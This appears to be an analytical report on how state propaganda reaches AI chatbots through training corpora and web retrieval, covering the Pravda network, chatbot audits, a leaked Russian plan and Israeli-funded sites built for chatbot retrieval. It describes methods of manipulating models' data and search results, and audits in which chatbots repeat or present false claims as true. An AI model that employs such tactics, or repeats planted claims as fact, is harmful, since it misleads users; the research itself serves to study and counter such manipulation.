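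In FineWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the blocking caused this, and other changes in the web or the crawl could have contributed. They found no decline in FineWeb's educational quality, as scored by a language model, so the loss of reliable news doesn't seem to be part of a general deterioration.

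### What Llama could recite

To find out whether propaganda in Common Crawl reaches a model, DFRLab used the opening sentences of known articles to test Llama 3.1 405B for memorization. It chose the base model, which has had no post-training, because post-training can hide what a model has memorized. Companies rarely release base models of this size, so DFRLab had few to choose from.

Llama's training data ends in December 2023. Most of the network's articles are newer, so the test could not show whether models learn from them. DFRLab used older Russian and Chinese material instead.

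| Text | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda articles | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Could not be tested properly |
| RT article on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
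| Articles on the Chinese Glassbridge sites | Pages without the article text | Not reproduced |
| Chinese state television's press release about an Iraq War documentary, March 2023 | Text present | Reproduced almost word for word |

The RT article is the clearest evidence that Russian state text has entered a large Western model, though it is less clear how the text got there. DFRLab thinks Llama had memorized the article because Common Crawl contained 17 copies. But after deduplication, Llama may have seen far fewer copies from RT's own site, and more from other sites that had reposted it.

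Doppelgänger's result does not establish whether the pages reached Llama's training data. DFRLab treats it as a sign that they did not, and Meta may have filtered them out. But models memorize so little of their training data that Llama could have trained on all 10,000 pages without being able to reproduce any of them.

The Glassbridge sites failed at an earlier stage. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites present state media articles as independent news. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl stored empty pages. The sites' designers presumably weren't thinking about Common Crawl. A developer whose own crawler runs JavaScript could still collect the articles.

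The press releases on the same sites load without JavaScript. Llama could supply the phone numbers and web addresses of firms linked to Glassbridge, and it could reproduce the release about the documentary. But PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes announcements to many websites, also carried that release. Llama may have learned it from any of those copies, so this is weak evidence that Glassbridge itself had any effect.

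DFRLab reports individual examples but not how often the test succeeded, so its results can't be used to estimate how much state propaganda Llama learned. Reciting a text also doesn't show that the text changed the model's answers to questions. A model that can continue an RT article from its first sentence might still call the article's claims false when asked about them. To show influence, researchers would have to compare the answers of models trained with and without the text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese scripted news.

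The Pravda network's pages are in Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that they have changed a model's weights. Developers can also exclude the pages before training, and *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding the network's domains. Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but they can get them from web searches.

A newer base model would allow a better test, though the network's copying would complicate it. A model that recited an article the network had taken from TASS might have learned the text from TASS. The network's own mistakes would be better evidence. ASP noticed that the network's automatic translations often write BRICS, the group of countries that includes Russia and China, as "BRIKS", after the Russian spelling. A model that completed one of the translated articles with errors like this would probably have learned the article from the network or from someone who had copied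 it.

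## How often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims

Several organisations have measured how often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims from the Pravda network and other Russian outlets. In these audits, they put a fixed set of questions to a model and score the answers. Their reported rates range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because they asked different kinds of questions and counted different things.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known figure in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported that the chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time. All ten did so at least once, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russian Disinformation 'Infects' AI Chatbots, Researchers Warn*.

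For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on April 22. They asked from Manchester and Bern, using the same web pages as ordinary users. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, they ran four separate copies of each one in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim in the question.

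Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, including whether Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, attributes the gap between the two tests' results to their methods. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules, and that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also say it counted answers that called a claim disinformation together with answers that repeated it. If so, NewsGuard's 33% includes some good answers, but nobody outside the company can tell how many without the prompts and scores.

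Timing may have contributed too. By late April NewsGuard's findings had been in the news for weeks, so a chatbot that searched for one of the claims could find articles calling it false. In November 2025 the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's prompts. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. An audit that names the false claims it used makes them easier to reject later, so repeating its questions may show an improvement even if the chatbots haven't changed.

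### Leading questions and obscure subjects

How a user words a question affects which sources a chatbot cites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions about NATO, peace talks, conscription, refugees and war crimes. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support such a view. Putting these 15 questions to four chatbots in five languages made 300 queries. The table paraphrases the questions on war crimes and gives the results for all five subjects.

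| Type | Question on war crimes | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Are there war crimes in Ukraine? | 11% |
| Biased | Why hasn't NATO condemned Ukraine's war crimes? | 18% |
| Malicious | I'm a journalist. Can you list war crimes by Ukrainians? | 24% |

Even the neutral questions brought up a Russian state source in about one answer in nine. But there were only five questions of each type, so different questions could easily change the percentages. A real journalist might also make some of the "malicious" requests. Results varied by subject too. Nearly a quarter of the queries about conscription brought up Russian state sources, and questions about peace talks produced twice as many citations of them as questions about refugees.

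Some auditors asked only leading questions. For Re:Baltica's *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025), journalists asked five chatbots four questions containing Kremlin messages, in Latvian and Russian. Four of the chatbots cited Russian-funded channels or sites that spread Kremlin narratives.

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and word-for-word excerpts, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe refused at first but complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused throughout. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) adds that chatbots sometimes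 complied just after finding web pages that said the outlets were under sanctions. RSF's test measures compliance with sanctions more than deception, since someone who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from.

The highest rate comes from questions about data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses news sites, tested models only on such subjects in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). One was the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which Russia's defence ministry said its forces had taken. According to GDI, they had not, and no mainstream outlet covered the supposed capture. GDI collected 128 answers about contested or false claims from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in question in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%.

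GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times. If it did the same with every question, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions. They also show only how the models respond when someone asks about a data void, not how often people do so.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger audit. The two Princeton researchers built a system that generates questions from both Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. The answers aligned with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time when the questions came from propaganda, and even less often when they came from news reports.

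In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro say earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they lacked scale. A small sample makes a rate less precise, but if the questions are representative, the rate is about as likely to be too low as too high. The choice of questions is a better explanation for a rate that is too high, and Greene and Shapiro also criticise earlier audits for not showing how the questions were constructed.

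None of these question sets is a sample of what people actually ask. Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would show how common leading questions and obscure subjects are. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports an estimate of real use by Insight News Media, which examined web traffic in the last quarter of 2025 and found that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik. Some of those visitors may have asked for RT, as RSF did, and the total is hard to interpret without knowing how many visits chatbots sent to other news sites.

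### Citing, mentioning and endorsing

GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model also questioned it. When asked about Volnoye, Claude said Russia's defence ministry had reported the capture, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could not find independent confirmation. It would be hard to give a better answer about an event that reliable outlets hadn't covered, but answers like this still count toward the 70%.

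Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. Mistral was also inconsistent. In its eight answers about Volnoye, it sometimes found no evidence of a capture, sometimes reported the ministry's statement with or without a warning, and sometimes presented the capture as fact.

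Demos, a British think tank, tested five models in three languages on 50 narratives from one sanctioned Russian outlet. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the models supported the claim in 16.6% of the 3,000 answers, gave no context about its source in 30.9%, and rejected it in 52%. Counting the answers without context as failures would raise the failure rate from 16.6% to 47.5%.

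The companies objected that Demos had not tested what the public uses. OpenAI told Euronews that it had offered the tested model only to developers and had since retired it. Mistral distinguished its raw models, which Demos tested, from its ready-made Vibe Work agent. These objections limit how far the 16.6% figure applies to the companies' consumer apps, though other businesses build products on the developer versions.

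Citations are easier to count than endorsements, but harder to interpret. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, counted citations because there is no universal standard for bias. It found that 57% of answers to questions about global conflicts cited state-aligned media. AllSides reported this figure under the headline *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The 57% covers several countries' media, so it isn't comparable with the Russian figures. ISD's 18% includes official Russian government channels, so an answer that cited the foreign ministry for Russia's position on peace talks would count, even if it also cited Ukraine's position.

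One chatbot can cite the Pravda network most often while another more often supports false claims. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network. Gemini never cited it, but gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a claim. In most of the others, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with a known disinformation campaign, but about a third of them presented the site as one of several "conflicting reports". Only one answer identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

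Citations also omit some of the sources a model uses. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways and that only one produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

| Audit | Questions | Models and answers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim, possibly including answers that flagged it | 33% |
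| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| | | | Citing the Pravda network | 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 15 questions, a third of them neutral | 4 chatbots, 300 answers | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 narratives from a sanctioned outlet | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Supporting the claim | 16.6% |
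| RSF, September 2026 | Requests for sanctioned outlets' news | 6 chatbots | Supplying it | 3 complied, 2 more after repeated requests |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | 2 models, 256 answers | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| | | | Presenting it as true | About 20% and 34% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

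Counting only answers that support a claim narrows the range to between 5% and about 34%. The upper end comes from questions that GDI chose because reliable coverage was missing. Audits that count similar things still differ somewhat because they tested different models on different claims, up to a year and a half apart.

The ranking of chatbots also depends on the measure. In Greene and Shapiro's audit, Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with Kremlin positions. Each company could accurately cite its own chatbot's result as evidence that the chatbot resists propaganda best.

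### Search results or training data

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they show little about what the models learned from their training data. Some news reports miss this distinction. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard audit it describes measured only the chatbots' answers.

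Some of the results must have come mainly from retrieval. Alyukov and colleagues told the chatbots to give web addresses for their sources, which encourages a search. GDI's claim about Volnoye dates from the summer of 2026, probably too late for either model's training data. Odessa Journal reports that OpenAI, responding to ISD's findings, attributed part of the problem to internet search results rather than direct manipulation of the model.

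The effect of language is also consistent with chatbots finding these sources through web search. In ISD's test, Russian state sources appeared in 9 of 60 answers each in French and German, and in 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian. The sources in the Spanish and Italian answers were mostly in English. By contrast, Waight and colleagues found consistent differences between Chinese and English answers about China, which they attribute to training data. If a chatbot searches English-language pages whatever the user's language, its answers are less likely to vary in this way.

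A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language comes closer to testing the models themselves, because the models could not search the web. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the government-sponsored institute worked with Propastop, a volunteer group that counters propaganda, to identify 14 broad kinds of Russian narrative. They asked 60 models 75 neutral, biased or manipulative questions in three languages. A language model scored each answer on a scale of 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points.

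Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, with a best score of 95.2, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. A Claude model also judged the answers, which might have biased the scores towards answers in its own style, though Propastop's experts checked the scoring.

Even without search, the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the training corpus. A model could score well because its corpus contained little Russian propaganda, or because its developers used post-training to teach it to reject the propaganda that was there. The benchmark also measures resistance to familiar narratives, about which the corpus presumably contains plenty of reliable text. A better test of the corpus's effect would turn search off and use questions about obscure stories that the Pravda network published before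 the model's training data ended. Repeating the questions with search on would show how much retrieval adds.

### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard attributed its results to LLM grooming. According to Axios, NewsGuard argued that the Pravda network was distorting models' answers by flooding both search results and web crawlers, which would affect retrieval as well as training. NewsGuard also cited a talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark is evidence that people close to Russian officials were discussing the idea, but not that the network's operators are acting on it.

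Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids instead. In their view, a chatbot that finds no reliable page on a subject uses whatever else it finds, without anyone having manipulated it. Their main evidence is how the Pravda citations were distributed among three kinds of question:

- In 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, the chatbots never cited the network.
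- In 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, they cited it 14 times, or about 9%.
- In 160 answers to questions that matched specific Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, they cited it 20 times, or 12.5%.

They argue that if grooming had worked, citations should have appeared across all three kinds. This is a good argument against the idea that bulk publishing has made chatbots favour the Kremlin on every subject. The low rates Greene and Shapiro found for ordinary questions about Ukraine are stronger evidence, because they come from far more questions. ISD's audit found only two links to Pravda sites, which also counts against the network's supposed reach.

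But a more limited kind of grooming would produce the same pattern as a data void, because the network's pages matter most on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. Copying everything takes little effort, though, and covers the obscure subjects too. Their test measured citations, which come from searches, so it can't show whether grooming works through training.

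Data voids explain why chatbots cite Pravda sites better than they explain why chatbots give false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link. The other 17 could have drawn on other websites or on training data, or the chatbots could have made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think this last explanation unlikely, because the chatbots did not fabricate web addresses and several chatbots gave the same false answers, but they accept that they cannot rule it out. GDI's results also leave the source of false answers unclear. When GDI kept 191 sites out of Claude's searches, the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, though it compared only 34 pairs.

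The two explanations are also compatible, because grooming explains why someone publishes the pages and data voids explain why a chatbot uses them. NewsGuard's staff combine them. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March 2025 audit, argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that Russia, China and Iran seed falsehoods that exploit gaps in online information. Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, writes in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation sites are often the only news sources models can access.

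Volnoye shows how closely the two can be connected. The village's capture was invented, so journalists had no real event to cover. Anyone who invents an event also creates a data void around it, which lasts until someone checks the story. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for good journalism. That would help with real but underreported subjects, but less with invented ones, because reporters can't debunk a story until it exists.

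Neither explanation accounts for the differences between models that face the same questions. In GDI's test, Claude read more high-risk Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral did, but presented fewer of their claims as true. Mistral's models also ranked in the bottom third of the Estonian benchmark, where they had no search results to draw on. Evidently, the pages a model finds matter, but so does how its developer trains it to handle doubtful claims.

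The product built around a model can also affect how reliable its answers are. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well even on these recent claims, but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results were less reliable.

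## A leaked Russian plan and a registered Israeli contract

Researchers had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from how its sites behaved, but documents from two other campaigns name AI systems as a target. One set leaked from a Russian agency that works for the Kremlin. American law required Israel's contractor to file the other on a public register in Washington. Waight and colleagues found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots, though according to Fortune (2026) they saw "every reason to believe" that governments would. When their study appeared in May 2026, the Israeli contract had been public for about eight months.

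### Project 2026

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a private Moscow firm that Ilya Gambashidze founded in 2002. It does what it calls "information warfare" for Russian officials, and the United States, Britain and the European Union have all sanctioned it. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, that Bloomberg News reviewed. The files include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites.

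Most of the files have no SDA logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they thought the files were genuine, partly because some of the proposals resemble SDA documents that came out in 2024. The websites provide firmer evidence. Screenshots of the operation's publishing system show 42 sites, and old internet records confirm that all 42 existed. Almost all shared one Russian internet address, which also appears in the files.

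The operators' plan, Project 2026, was to build a network of reference sites modelled on Wikipedia, along with news outlets and fake think tanks, to influence what people find through search engines and chatbots. The plan also covered ordinary social media work, such as republishing 30 to 40 of French opposition politicians' posts a day.

Much of this may never have existed outside the documents.

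| Part of the plan | What the files propose or claim | What Bloomberg found | Taken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia for Armenia | A copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian changes, hosted in Turkey | Three sites with copied Wikipedia pages | Yes, on June 9, 2026 |
| Encyclopaedia for Germany | 200,000 pages already created | No named websites | Unknown |
| Sites in the publishing system | 42 sites in screenshots | Records of all 42 | Unknown |
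| False think tanks | Institutes that publish Kremlin-friendly content | A site called the World Center for Strategic Studies | Unknown |

The figure of 200,000 German pages comes from the planners' own document, dated January 15. If the pages exist, most are probably unedited copies of Wikipedia, because the plan was to edit only 100 articles a month, or 1,200 a year, which is 0.6% of the total. The copies could make the site look like a real encyclopaedia and bring in visitors from search engines. They would be much less useful in a training corpus, where deduplication should remove most of them.

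The German plan also aimed to "train" six AI platforms a month with the edited articles. An outside agency can't train another company's model, so "train" may mean publishing text for crawlers to collect or pasting articles into a conversation with a chatbot. The monthly target fits retrieval better than pretraining, which is much slower.

The Armenian sites did exist, but the evidence connecting them with the SDA is circumstantial. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian role, and the company that hosted one of the sites, spyurk.cyou, had an office there. Websites run by SNG-Media, which a leaked brochure describes as working with the SDA, credited spyurk.cyou for pictures available on Wikipedia and elsewhere. The three sites were registered in January, but the proposal's metadata dates from April 14, so the proposal may describe work that had already begun.

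According to the proposal, the encyclopaedia would attribute invented crimes to a leading politician and reach 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Armenia voted on June 7, less than eight weeks after the proposal's date. With so little time, the planners must have been relying on readers, search engines and retrieval. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the subject of several false Russian stories, won decisively. Two days later, the hosting provider suspended the sites.

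Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because keeping them up to date takes many editors. This is a serious problem for a site that wants regular readers, but less of one for a site written for crawlers, which doesn't need them, even though its copied articles would still go out of date.

Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, worries most about smaller languages, because AI companies may have too few specialists in them to spot manipulative sources. But the pages Bloomberg found on the three Armenian sites were in Russian, so this weakness would hardly have mattered there.

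The World Center for Strategic Studies rewrites articles from established journals to fit Kremlin talking points. One piece summarises a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations but adds the conclusion that Europe faces a political and economic crisis. OpenAI has described a similar site, the International Burke Institute, in its account of a Russian influence campaign. The institute listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copied from elsewhere. The institute may have no connection with the SDA.

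The leaked chats also suggest that the Kremlin supervised the agency. In them, Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Kremlin's information directorate, discusses funding and approvals. In July 2024 she wrote that they were waiting for a go-ahead from "SVK", probably Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff. But that message is older than the German and Armenian plans and concerns unspecified applications, so it doesn't prove that the Kremlin approved either encyclopaedia.

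### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires firms that do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department. They must file their contracts, label the material they distribute, and file copies of it. According to Sludge (2025), Clock Tower X registered on September 18, 2025. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. The U.S. Department of Justice lists the firm's client as the State of Israel, through the German branch of the advertising group Havas.

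The first contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025. In it, Clock Tower X promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the name of OpenAI's models, but the work also covered other companies' chatbots. The contract included many other tasks. Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that at least 80% of the content was for young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. The contract also required at least 50 million impressions (views of a post or advertisement) a month.

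Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, found a filing of December 26, 2025 that increased the contract's value to $9 million. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed another agreement, with seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* gives a total of $46.5 million, the sum of the original $6 million, the $9 million and the $31.5 million. If the $9 million already included the original $6 million, as Poulson's account suggests, the total is $40.5 million.

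Neither total shows how much was spent on influencing chatbots. The June agreement describes every payment as "Digital Advertising" and gives the purpose as a national campaign against antisemitism. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Israel's campaign also paid for AI-generated text messages, advertising in conservative media and approaches to influencers. The filings don't show how much went to the websites, but it was probably a small part.

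The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counted at least 11 websites by March 2026, each with its own theme. Paxpoint presents Israel as committed to peace, Allyvia explains how the alliance benefits Americans, and Fact Signal looks like a fact-checking service. Drop Site describes one article claiming that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations, and another casting doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom Israeli forces killed in 2024. Within weeks of the US and Israeli attack on Iran in late February 2026, the network had published hundreds of pages about the war. According to Sludge (2026), some said that Iranians had celebrated the strikes.

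Most of these sites average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site, and when Poulson looked, the video at the centre of Allyvia's homepage had 364 views. The sites therefore contribute almost nothing to the 50 million monthly impressions, most of which presumably must come from advertising and social media. The Pravda network's tiny readership could have several explanations, but the contract offers an explanation for why these sites have so few visitors.

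Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explains how Parscale's team designed the sites. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which his firm invests, helped the team build an imitation AI platform and test whether it used their pages. The platform was most likely to pick up information with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said nobody can persuade AI systems directly, but publishers can make their pages more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question.

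Stouffer was describing retrieval. Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* interpreted the same contract clause as a plan to create material that could shape training data. The clause is vague enough to cover both. Stouffer knows the work firsthand, but he also has a reason to make it sound harmless.

### Parscale's defence

Every Clock Tower X site has a statement in its footer that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". Parscale told the Washington Examiner that it had uncovered nothing, since his filings already disclosed the sites. He denied that this was a "foreign influence campaign". He said the sites correct false Iranian claims that news outlets repeat without checking, and that making sure AI systems have accurate information is "ethical and critical".

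This is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, though the law requires the label. The sites' names and designs still suggest independent organisations, and visitors have to reach the bottom of the page to learn otherwise. Craig Holman, who studies lobbying at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the newspaper he had never heard of a lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results in this way.

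Parscale's argument depends on whether the individual articles are accurate, but a site can publish only true statements and still mislead readers by choosing which ones to include. Clock Tower X's contract sets "sentiment movement", a change in how its audience feels, as the measure of the firm's work.

### A think tank written by AI

In August 2026 Politico reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website created by another Israeli contractor. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that Piro, an American advertising firm, runs the site for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, again through Havas. The site published more than 100 articles in less than a month. The articles have no bylines, and each headline is a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?"

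404 Media ran three of the articles through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and it classified everything except the bibliographies as written by AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that another detector, GPTZero, flagged 11 of 12 randomly chosen articles as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but since two of them agree, AI very likely wrote most of the text.

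The site also has an llms.txt file, which is meant to make a website easier for language models to read. The articles have footnotes and a neutral tone, and some contradict the Israeli government. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted the idea that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, but one article calls that idea "weak and full of exceptions". Other passages are hard to follow, and 404 Media compares some of the answers to "word salad".

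For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the Hanover Institute put 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while Reddit's results supported it by about seven to one.

Piro's agreement with Havas, unlike Clock Tower X's, does not explicitly mention influencing AI. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's work was to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". But Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and Rosenberg has advertised on LinkedIn that the firm spent months working out how chatbots construct their answers. The case that Hanover's articles are for chatbots is strong, but it is an inference from the articles' design and Piro's advertising.

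The filings include two Havas invoices, for $900,000 and $100,000. The larger one covers services such as audience research, scriptwriting and distribution on social media, so the articles may have cost much less than the combined $1 million.

Thakker (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Israel funded another site, IsraelFact.com, as part of a $1 million effort. The site published at least 119 articles in a month, also with questions as headlines. Its disclaimer is much plainer than Clock Tower X's and begins "Israel pays for this site."

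### Which chatbots used the sites

Several news organisations have tested whether chatbots cite the Israeli sites. Politico's test of Hanover is the hardest to assess because later accounts disagree about who ran it. CTech, the English edition of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*, credits Politico's reporters. Midlane (2026), in *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, credits Piro, which would make the result closer to a sales claim. Midlane also describes a test by Novara Media and another by the *Jerusalem Post*.

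| Test in 2026 | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner, March | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not cite them |
| Axios, April | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT did not cite them |
| Drop Site News, July | Clock Tower X | Perplexity and Copilot cited them |
| Politico, August | Hanover | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it |
| *Jerusalem Post*, August | Hanover | Perplexity relied on it heavily |
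| Novara Media, August | Hanover | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not cite it |

The results could differ because the journalists asked different questions, or because search results change. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches the web through other companies' systems and that its results can vary from one moment to the next. The rise in citations after April could mean that search engines had begun ranking Clock Tower X's sites higher, but Drop Site didn't test the same chatbots that had not cited them earlier. Perplexity appears in all three positive results, though it also did not cite Hanover in Novara's test.

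Drop Site's most striking example was a question to Perplexity about whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered only "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source. Allyvia exists to promote that cooperation, so the question suited the site unusually well. The example also doesn't prove that the site affected Perplexity's answer, because nobody knows what Perplexity would have answered without it.

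In a separate test, Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that the site was part of an Israeli operation, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. Because the question named the site, the test measured whether chatbots pass on the disclosure, not whether they would find Paxpoint by themselves. According to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Perplexity spokesperson replied that its answers include links so that people can read the originals and reach their own conclusions. Paxpoint's disclosure is in the site's footer, so readers would see it there only if they opened the link and scrolled down.

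The evidence about training data is weaker. Drop Site used Anthropic's Claude Fable to count the network's pages in Common Crawl, and checked a sample by hand. Common Crawl began archiving the sites early in 2026. Drop Site calls the number of pages "a drop in the bucket" of the archive, but argues that they matter, relying on research into how a few hundred documents can affect a model.

Responsible Statecraft goes further and reports that Drop Site found Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. A chatbot citing the sites, or a page from them appearing in Common Crawl, would not establish that the models were trained on them.

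### Hidden and labelled campaigns

The SDA planned to hide its role, while Israel's contractors disclosed theirs. The difference is largely due to where they work. FARA applies to American firms like Clock Tower X and Piro, but the SDA operates from Moscow, beyond the reach of American prosecutors. Israel has also run a hidden campaign. Michigan Public (2024) reported that an Israeli watchdog had traced five websites to the consulting firm STOIC. According to the *New York Times*, Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress.

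Disclosure makes the Israeli sites much easier for AI developers to exclude or label, because the contractors have to file copies of their material and developers can find the websites in the public record. With the SDA's German encyclopaedia, a developer wouldn't know which domains to look for. But the disclosure on the Israeli pages may not survive in a training corpus, because programs that extract the main text of a web page often discard the footer. A model could then learn an article's claims without any indication that Israel had paid for them.

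The campaigns also differ in scale. The SDA wanted the size and appearance of an encyclopaedia, and copied most of the text. Israel's contractors published hundreds of articles, many written as answers to likely questions. That is far fewer than the Pravda network's 18,000 a day, but one page that closely matches a question may be enough for retrieval. In pretraining, the same pages would probably have little effect, because people have written so much else about Israel and Gaza.

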